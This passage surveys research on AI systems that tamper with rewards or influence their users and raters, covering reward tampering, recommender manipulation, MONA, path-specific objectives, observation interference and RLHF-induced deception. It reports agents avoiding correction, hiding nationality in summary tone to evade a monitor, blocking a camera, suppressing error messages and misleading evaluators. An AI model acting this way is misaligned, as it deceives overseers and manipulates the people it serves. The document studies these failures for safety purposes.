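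Fixing the policy stops the agent from choosing its teacher, but designers must then choose the policy, and their choice can determine the result. If the policy had been to visit the father, his answer would have become the correct one. If it had been to do nothing, nobody would have asked either parent, and the agent would have kept half its weight on each career.

Finally, Armstrong and colleagues note that designers would have to define "asking" and "parent". In the simulation, asking means entering a particular square. A real system would need to work out whether a sarcastic remark counts as an answer, and whether a text message sent from the mother's phone came from her.

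### Following the arrows

Everitt and colleagues study the same problem in their work on reward tampering, using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows connect the agent's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the agent's rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Even then, the incentive is not certain, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

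The method was applied to a version of the grid with rocks and diamonds. The agent starts with a reward function that gives reward for rocks, but the user wants diamonds and will correct the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also avoid the user, or step on two squares that reverse the values of rocks and diamonds. Five agent designs behave differently in this environment when they act optimally.

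| Design | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever its reward function pays at each moment | Makes rocks and diamonds both valuable, and collects both |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and plans for changes to that function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and plans as if that function will never change | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
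| Treats the user's goal as a hidden fact and the correction as evidence (direct learning) | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Pursues the goal the user would have set under a fixed policy (counterfactual learning) | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The tampering in the first design can also arise outside this grid. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that can rewire its own reward above anything it could earn honestly. If rewiring guarantees that higher reward at every later step, an agent that maximises its total expected reward will rewire whenever it can, whatever it believes about the world.

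Direct learning and counterfactual learning both remove the reason to steer. In direct learning, the agent's decisions do not affect the user's goal. The agent can affect what the user tells it, but this information affects the reward only through the agent's later decisions. The agent's only reason to influence the user's answers is therefore to make them more informative. A commenter on *uninfluenceable agents*, a forum post about the counterfactual method, imagines that supporters of value learning would find it obvious that a learner's conclusions should depend only on facts settled at the start.

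A wish for better information can itself be harmful. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to find out more about their preferences. Their proof assumes that the user's answers don't affect the rest of the world, but research on surveys and eyewitnesses shows that answering a question can change the person who answers. The proof also treats the user's goal as fixed, so it leaves out systems that change what a person wants.

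Direct learning also depends heavily on the observation model, which describes how people's answers relate to their goals. The agent never sees the true reward, so it has no data to correct a mistake in this model. Everitt and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe answers the agent has tampered with. If an agent frightens someone into agreeing and its model doesn't account for fear, it will accept the agreement as sincere, even though it didn't intend to deceive itself.

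Counterfactual learning doesn't need designers to specify this model, provided the agent can learn how the user makes corrections and the user would make them in the same way under the fixed policy. But the agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose the user learns something important from the agent's work and so changes the goal. The user would not have learned it under the fixed policy, so the agent may continue to pursue the old goal.

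A diagram can also be incomplete. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that this kind of analysis starts from a given diagram. If the designers left out an arrow, such as one from a question to the person's state of mind, the agent may have an incentive that the diagram doesn't show.

### Allowing people to correct the process

People who find that a system is learning the wrong thing will want to change how it learns, which conflicts with the conditions above. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", because the agent can influence what they decide to change. An uninfluenceable process avoids this only if its designers get a great deal right in advance, and value learning is useful mainly because designers can't do that.

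The conflict is also relevant to current plans for AI agents. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* examines a proposal for reinforcement learning agents that users could steer towards any behaviour they wanted, and argues that the proposal would instead produce systems that cooperate only while doing so serves their own goals.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will change that process. The agent then has no reason to prevent or provoke a change. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that keeps the current reward function, which the user can still correct by hand. This makes the user the final safeguard, so it works only if the user can tell that something is wrong. A user whom the system has misled, even by accident, may see no reason to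 step in.

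## Influence that changes what a person wants

A user whose preferences a system has changed may approve of the result even when they know all the facts, whereas a misled user may object once they learn them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant learned during training to maximise its user's satisfaction, and soothing Alice's worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food regularly and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the original instruction.

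### When the reward function can change

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to a dynamic-reward MDP. This adds a set of conditions the person can be in, and each condition θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities cover the person as well as the world:

$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

An action can therefore change both the state s and how the person scores everything that happens. The condition θ includes anything that affects those scores, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, so the model doesn't distinguish someone who has reconsidered from someone who has come to believe a lie. The model also assumes that the person always has definite preferences, although people sometimes form a preference only when asked.

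In the main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions differently:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

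Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the scores that Bob gives at each step. If it does nothing for H steps, it earns 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, it earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1). Inaction earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but influence earns more over three (100 versus 30), so over three steps the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

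Ordinary Bob never wants the system to show him such material, while Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it, and each wants his preference to hold even if he becomes the other. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

The scores alone can't show which Bob is right. In another example, Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to keep nudging her. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the system in Bob's example to leave him alone, but the scores are the same in both cases. A rule that uses only the scores must treat Bob and Diana alike, so deciding which influence is legitimate requires other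 information.

A defender of adding up scores might reply that Bob's scores are wrong. If he so dislikes the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step low enough to outweigh everything that follows. But the other Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Adding up scores also assumes that a point means the same thing to both versions of a person. Carroll and colleagues give an example where this assumption leads to a bad result. Both the original and the influenced person prefer inaction to influence by 5 points, but the influenced person scores everything higher. The original person gives inaction 5 and influence 0, while the influenced person gives them 25 and 20. Two steps of inaction total 10 points, while influence followed by inaction totals 25. A system that maximizes the total therefore influences the person,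 even though both versions prefer inaction.

### Why neither a long nor a short horizon is safe

An agent's horizon is the number of future steps it takes into account. Carroll and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon makes influence worthwhile. Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states, no randomness and two reward functions, where the change from the first function to the second is permanent. If some policy earns a higher average score per step after the change than any policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough.

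This is because the loss from influence occurs once and the gain recurs. Bob's case isn't strictly covered, since he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar. If ordinary Bob gave the first conspiracy theory a score of −10,000 instead of −100, influence would still produce a net gain for any system that looked at least 113 steps ahead. A person's strong objection can delay the point at which influence produces a net gain, but can't prevent that point from being reached.

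A system that looked only one or two steps ahead would leave ordinary Bob alone, but short horizons don't prevent harmful influence that is rewarded immediately. Suppose a user who trusts a news site gives an ordinary article 5 points and clickbait 8, but clickbait leaves the user disillusioned, and a disillusioned user gives everything 1 point. (The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from Carroll and colleagues.) A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait. A system that looks two steps ahead starts with an ordinary article, because that gets at least 5 + 5 = 10 points, while starting with clickbait gets 8 + 1 = 9. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested longer horizons as a way to reduce clickbait.

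Lengthening the horizon may remove the incentive for clickbait but make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes longer. The effect can also reverse as the horizon grows. In one problem that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence isn't worthwhile over five steps or fewer, becomes worthwhile over six to fifteen, and stops being worthwhile at sixteen.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would watch during the whole session. The length of a session depends on what the system recommends later, so a system that chooses one video at a time may still plan ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company repeatedly retrains such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one trained to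 plan for the whole session. Real recommenders meet these conditions only roughly, since their predictions contain errors and their users and content keep changing.

### Whose evaluation should count?

If no horizon is safe, designers have to decide which version of the person should judge the system. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What influence it rewards | Where it fails |
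|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Changes that lead to higher scores later | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Anything that wins approval afterwards | Influences Bob even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Whatever serves the original wishes | Can entrench those wishes |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Whatever that person would favour | Can't help people improve on how they would have changed anyway |
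| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | None | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Changes that pay at once | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Whatever that version favours | Designers may choose the wrong version |
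| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Changes that no version considers worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come closest to real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. Both matches are approximate, since neither method was designed with changing preferences in mind.

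Evaluating everything by a person's initial preferences can stop them from changing when they should, even though it seems to remove the system's reason to change those preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the best policy by his initial preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers, the system ignores his new wishes and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. Retraining the system periodically may not help, because Bob will again say that he wants to stay as he is. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user with unhealthy patterns of thought might encourage those patterns, even if the user would have come to question them.

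Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores every further step −10. An assistant that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

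An assistant could instead check Derek's preferences before each step and plan as if they will never change, like the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid that accepted its user's correction. The assistant would still push him into poetry, but would stop encouraging him once he hated it. This approach doesn't help Bob if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, because the assistant would follow his present wishes and keep him that way.

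ParetoUD takes a more cautious approach. A policy π passes its first test, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability, if every version of the person would give it at least as high an expected total as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that it couldn't make better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This works well for someone stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher if every version agrees that staying stuck is worst. The system may then encourage either career, even though the future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which is better.

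For Bob, only inaction passes. By ordinary Bob's standards, each conspiracy theory scores 110 points lower than doing nothing, and no other action can make up the difference. Tired Diana has the same scores, so the test never allows her trainer to nudge her, even if she would be grateful a few minutes later. A more capable system has more trouble passing, because it can change a person in more ways and each possible version of the person has a veto. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

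### Penalising shifts in users' tastes

A less strict approach allows some influence but makes it costly. In their 2022 study of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues tried this in four steps:

1. They trained a neural network on records of what a recommender had shown people and what they had picked. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the network estimated them, and an assumed formula similar to the Boltzmann model turned those estimates into predicted choices. Training adjusted the network until its predictions matched the real choices.
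2. They used the network to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender, and under one that picks items at random.
3. They measured how much users would have valued the items they picked if the new recommender had never influenced their preferences. A large gap between this value and the value they actually placed on the items is a warning sign.
4. They trained a recommender to maximise the sum of three values, judging the same items by users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

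All the users were simulated, since testing the method requires knowing their true preferences. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most started near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes moved towards 270 degrees made more predictable choices, which gave the recommender more engagement. A system that planned ahead could therefore increase engagement by pushing everyone towards 270 degrees, and it did this when trained without a penalty.

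| Value of the items users picked, judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Planning ahead, no penalty | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead produced the most engagement, but users picked things that they would originally have valued slightly negatively. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company that earns money from engagement may not accept. The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum, so its high sum isn't independent evidence that users were better off.

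These results came from training and testing with the simulated users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender on the network's estimates instead, its true sum was still 15.52. An unpenalised recommender trained the same way was manipulative. Its true sum was 3.36, but the network estimated it at 7.17, more than twice as high. The network ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a company that used such estimates to decide whether a system was safe enough to release could make a serious mistake.

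The penalty covers only what the network models as preferences, so it can miss changes in mood or beliefs. Real preferences probably also depend on beliefs in more complicated ways than the simulated ones did. The method's baseline isn't true inaction, since even a random recommender determines what people see.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

A short-sighted system can learn to show people clickbait because it ignores later harm. *MONA* offers a possible answer, which is to have an overseer forecast the consequences of the agent's actions. An overseer who knows that clickbait destroys trust can give it a low rating, while the agent, still trained one step at a time, gains nothing from a long campaign to change someone.

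The paper tests the method in three settings. In the first, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns reward when the program passes those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. The short-sighted model's programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

The second setting involves loan applications. The model first rewrites an application as a summary that omits the applicant's nationality, then decides using only that summary. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. For example, it described the finances of an English applicant more negatively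 than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. The short-sighted model didn't learn to do this, because it wasn't rewarded for writing summaries that helped with the later decision.

In the third setting, an agent in a small grid was meant to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block so that it could push both into the hole for more reward. The short-sighted agent pushed in only one block, as intended, and often still did so when the researchers added errors to the overseer's predictions.

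The protection failed when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the summary earned approval if that decision turned out well. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because this helped it win approval. The overseer must therefore judge whether an action looks sensible without using its actual outcome. When the action influences people, the overseer has to predict how it will change them, the same problem that makes the inaction baseline so hard to estimate.

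None of the three settings included a person whose preferences could change, so they test the method against multi-step schemes but not against influence on users. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about a single step, so if the user is also the overseer, it can gain from one flattering or persuasive answer. Bob has the same problem under final reward, where one step is enough.

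The method also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that at first looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. A short-sighted agent would have been unlikely to learn such a move. Partly for this reason, the paper advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, whose risks it described as limited, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

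### Removing the reward for influence

An agent could also plan far ahead but gain nothing from changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into ordinary parts, which the agent may use to earn reward, and "delicate" parts, which it shouldn't use as a means to an end. A part is delicate if designers can't easily write a reward function for it and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example.

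Let Z stand for the delicate part. An ordinary agent chooses the action a with the highest expected reward, including any reward that comes from changing Z. A path-specific agent calculates the reward as if Z had developed the way it would have after some default action ā:

$$\text{ordinary: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\,Z_a)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{path-specific: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

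Here U is the total reward, Z_a is how the delicate part develops after action a, and Z_ā is how it develops after the default. In Bob's case, the default is to do nothing, so he remains his ordinary self. The agent therefore scores every conspiracy theory at −100, however far ahead it plans, and never shows him one.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but someone is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. This agent never has a reason to push anyone, but it also has no reason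 to be careful near the river.

Designers can choose the default by freezing the person's preferences at their starting values, assuming a simple rule for how preferences normally develop, or simulating what would have happened under a trusted policy. Several methods from the previous two sections, including decoupled approval and counterfactual learning, are versions of this idea. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper places path-specific objectives closest to natural-shifts reward, which handles Derek's case badly. Without the assistant he would keep his ambition, so a system that judges by that ambition still pushes him into a life he will hate.

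There are practical obstacles too. Beyond a single step, designers generally can't determine from experiments how much of an action's effect flows through the delicate part. They can calculate it in a simulation, but the result depends on how accurately the simulation represents people. They also have to diagram what affects what, find some way to observe the person's state of mind, and decide which parts of a person count as delicate.

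### Drift that nobody intended

A more basic limitation appeared when Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated recommenders. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best. Recommenders that happened to make users more predictable scored better and tended to spread. The path-specific version removed this advantage by scoring each recommender as if it hadn't affected users' preferences. It still let recommenders win users' loyalty, which Farquhar and colleagues considered a fair reward for good service.

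The change slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, and in this simulation that made them like it even more. Preferences drifted somewhat even when a recommender chose articles at random. This is also a problem for the penalty method, which treats users' development under random recommendations as natural.

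Removing an incentive protects people only if actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to harm it, a property Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. However, they say that stability seems hard to prove and that earlier methods relied on it implicitly.

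Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore define an incentive for influence by its results. An objective creates one if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the agent did nothing, even if the agent gains nothing from the difference. This definition can cover drift that a diagram of the agent's incentives would not show. Suppose the articles that someone finds most interesting also radicalise them. A recommender will then radicalise that person by making good recommendations, even though it gains nothing from doing so.

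## Control over what the person sees

People whose preferences never change can still give misleading information about them if they can't see what they are judging. An assistant often decides what they see, for example when it searches the web and returns only a summary. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved that the best possible assistant sometimes has to hide information from a person, even when it fully shares that person's goals.

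### When one signal is less informative than another

A thermometer that shows whole degrees is less informative than one that shows tenths, because someone can round the finer reading but can't recover the tenths from the rounded number. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell made this idea precise. One signal is at most as informative as a second if someone could produce the first from the second without knowing the true state of the world. The method may involve chance, such as adding random noise.

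Let P(o | s) be the probability that the first signal shows o in state s. A second signal P̂ is at most as informative if some rule F satisfies

$$\hat P(\hat o\mid s)=\sum_o F(\hat o\mid o)\,P(o\mid s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

where F(ô | o) is the chance of turning o into ô. The rule has to be the same in every state, since a rule that depended on the state would add information. Some signals can't be ranked this way. Nobody can work out the temperature from a barometer or the air pressure from a thermometer, so neither instrument is more informative than the other.

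Emmons and colleagues apply the definition to assistance games, in which a person and an assistant receive the same reward but only the person knows which outcomes earn it. In their version, each may see only part of the world. An action by the assistant counts as observation interference if another available action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative signal. An assistant that skips a report to save an hour of work isn't interfering in this sense, because writing the report would have informed the person but also used up that hour.

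Someone who decides alone and uses information well never does worse with a more informative signal, because they can ignore the extra information. When an assistant is involved, a more informative signal may leave them worse off.

### Hiding options that won't work

Suppose a person wants to install CUDA, software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips, and asks for a list of available versions. There are five, but only two are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which two, but it can't send messages and can only remove entries from the list. A person who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant hides the three incompatible versions, the person always succeeds, even if they don't know that anything is missing.

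The assistant hides entries here only to pass on something it knows. Emmons and colleagues proved that it doesn't need to hide anything for this purpose if it has no private information or can send the person unlimited messages. It can replace each act of hiding with the open alternative, and the person can ignore the extra information and act exactly as before, so the pair loses nothing. This requires the person to know what the assistant would have hidden, which they can work out if they know everything the assistant knows.

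The proof assumes that messages take no time or effort to read and that people understand them perfectly. Real messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant even when an assistant can send text.

Hiding an entry can also be informative if the person knows the rule behind it. If they know that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, assuming that the person knows the assistant's policy, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids this interference. Real users rarely know such rules, which is a reason for assistants to disclose them. A learner that doesn't account for the filter could also wrongly infer that someone who never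 picks version 7 dislikes it.

### A false choice that reveals a preference

An assistant may also need to learn something that only the person knows. In another example, a person chooses between two machines in a computing cluster. They care a lot about whether a machine uses graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about which company made the processors. Today both machines have ordinary processors, but the assistant can make one look like a graphics machine. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a graphics machine and an ordinary one on the person's behalf.

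The person's favourite brand is worth 1 point today, and the right type of machine is worth 10 points later. If the person is equally likely to prefer either type, the two displays compare as follows:

| | Today's choice | Later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True display | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False display | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

With the true display, the person picks their favourite brand, so the assistant learns nothing about which type they prefer and has to guess later. With the false display, the person's choice reveals which type they prefer, but the brand they get is left to chance.

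This reason no longer applies if the person and the assistant can message each other, because the person can then state the preference. Messages from the assistant alone aren't enough, since the person has the missing information. The person could also use today's choice as a code, picking the first machine to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary". That also averages 10.5 points, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible that people would give up their immediate preference to follow such a code. They accept that an assistant with one decision to make should simply ask, but they are concerned with cases where it has so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden.

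The false display makes the reading more informative about the preference that matters most, but it misleads the person about the machines. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still hold accurate probabilities about what is really there. A user who doesn't know the policy would be deceived. Such a test has the same problem as the fabricated failures that Biechy and colleagues warned developers against.

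### Telling an error-prone person less

An assistant can have a reason to hide information even when it and the person know the same things. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values. A short summary shows only which setting is better, so a person who reads only the summary expects the better one to be worth 4.

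A person who follows the Boltzmann model makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With β = 1, the average results are:

$$\text{manual: }\ \tfrac12\cdot 7\cdot\frac{e^7}{e^7+1}+\tfrac12\cdot 1\cdot\frac{e^1}{e^1+1}\approx 3.86$$

$$\text{summary: }\ 4\cdot\frac{e^4}{e^4+1}\approx 3.93$$

When only 1 point is at stake, the person chooses wrongly about 27% of the time after reading the manual, compared with about 2% after reading the summary, whatever is at stake. The summary does better because it makes an unimportant choice look important. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include the manual's length.

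This advantage shrinks towards zero as β grows and the person makes fewer errors, since someone who never errs chooses correctly with either document. It reverses when β falls below about 0.77, because a very careless person benefits more from knowing when 7 points are at stake. Emmons and colleagues proved more generally that, for a single decision, extra information does no harm if β is low enough. A communication channel doesn't remove the assistant's reason to prefer the summary, because neither side has anything new to tell the other. A learner that uses the summary also loses information, because the person's choices no longer show whether the preference was strong or weak.

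In a simulation, Emmons and colleagues combined private information with human error. A person picks one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant can't send messages but can hide products. In the table, the assistant sees the second number for two products and hides the products it expects to be worst. The table gives the exact average payoffs at the two extremes of human accuracy.

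| Products hidden | Person picks at random | Person always picks the highest visible number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

When a person picks at random, the best assistant hides all but one product. This improves the result, but the person's choice no longer provides evidence of what they want, because they had only one option. When a person chooses carefully, the best assistant hides only one product, because hiding more would waste what the person knows.

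### Looking better than one is

The assistant in these games knows that it shares the person's reward and has to learn what that reward is. Sharing the reward can also give it a reason to reveal bad news. In one example, an installation fails half the time, and an experiment that depends on the installation earns 1 point if it worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the person does best not to run the experiment and gets 0. With a log, they run it only after a successful installation and average 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on.

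Ordinary RLHF can reward the opposite behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) shows that if raters see only part of what an AI system did, but the training procedure treats their ratings as fully informed, the system learns to do whatever looks best to the raters.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant's installations succeed half the time. A success is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error message −2, and a failure with the message suppressed −5, because a hidden failure is harder to repair. Doing nothing is worth 0. A rater who finds no message in the log thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it did nothing.

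| | Average rating | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Shows error messages | 4 | 4 |
| Suppresses error messages | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to suppress errors. If the rater thought a hidden failure was more than 40% likely, showing errors would get the higher rating. Lang and colleagues call the bad outcome deceptive inflation, in which the policy makes raters overestimate it more and so gets a better rating.

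Scepticism can cause a different problem. In their other example, the assistant installs a package whose normal log is empty after a success. A rater who suspects that an empty log means the assistant skipped the work will give the assistant a low rating. The assistant can earn a higher one by producing a long, detailed log, even though the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Telling raters to be more suspicious may therefore replace hidden errors with wasted effort.

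Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training on such ratings favours a policy that isn't truly the best, provided that what the rater sees depends on the state without any randomness. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its value as it appears to the rater. Their difference is the average overestimate E⁺ minus the average underestimate E⁻:

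$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=E^+-E^-$$

The policy that training favours has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger. Either the overestimate has grown, which is called deceptive inflation, or the underestimate has shrunk at the expense of true value, which is called overjustification.

### Allowing for what the rater believes

A learner could try to correct for the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues asked what it could recover from the ratings if it knew exactly what the rater believes after each observation. Sometimes it can recover everything it needs to choose a policy, but not in the example of the suppressed errors. There, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was set to suppress messages. The learner can therefore infer from the ratings only the average value the rater places on success with and without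 suppression, weighted by how likely each seems to the rater. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with messages suppressed, and undervalues ordinary success enough to keep that average the same, would produce exactly the same ratings, and an assistant that adopted it would still suppress errors.

In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck, because the ratings in that test were compatible with more than one reward function. They also proved that without this ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

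Nobody could write down a real rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose describing those beliefs with a limited number of features. Their example is a simulated robot hand from a 2017 experiment. Raters sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of a ball, because on video the hand appeared to be holding the ball. A learner with a model of these beliefs can attribute the raters' approval to grasping the ball, which is what they wanted.

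The model treats a rating as the sum of the features the rater thinks are present, each multiplied by how much the rater likes it. If a rater gives 7 points to an attempt they believe was quick and successful, and 2 points to one they believe was quick but unsuccessful, then success must be worth 5 points. If the rater believed that every quick attempt had succeeded and every slow one had failed, the learner couldn't tell how much the rater likes each feature. It would also need ratings of attempts the rater believed were quick but unsuccessful or slow but successful, unless speed and success always go together in reality too.

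Lang and Forré also proved that the learner can use a richer list of features than the rater's if weighted sums of that list's entries reproduce the rater's features in a way that fits the rater's beliefs. They suggest building such a list from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

### An experiment with real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) seemed to show that RLHF makes language models better at misleading people. They trained small models on two tasks and asked people to judge the results. For the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its answer. The judges, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had the passage and three minutes for each answer. For the programming task, ten students had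 ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task | What training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A reward model trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
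| Reading | A reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

Wen and colleagues report the rises as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs on both tasks. They approved more outputs overall, although the models had barely improved. Evaluators spent at least as long on the outputs produced after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

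A critique presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference disputes that this was normal RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task never saw the passage. The language model saw only the passage's opening during training. The full critique reports that, according to GPT-4o, 88.6% of the shortened training passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model that can't learn to answer correctly because it lacks the information can still learn to sound right.

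Chandna and colleagues then used general chatbot preferences to retrain a model for the reading task. They supplied the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers.

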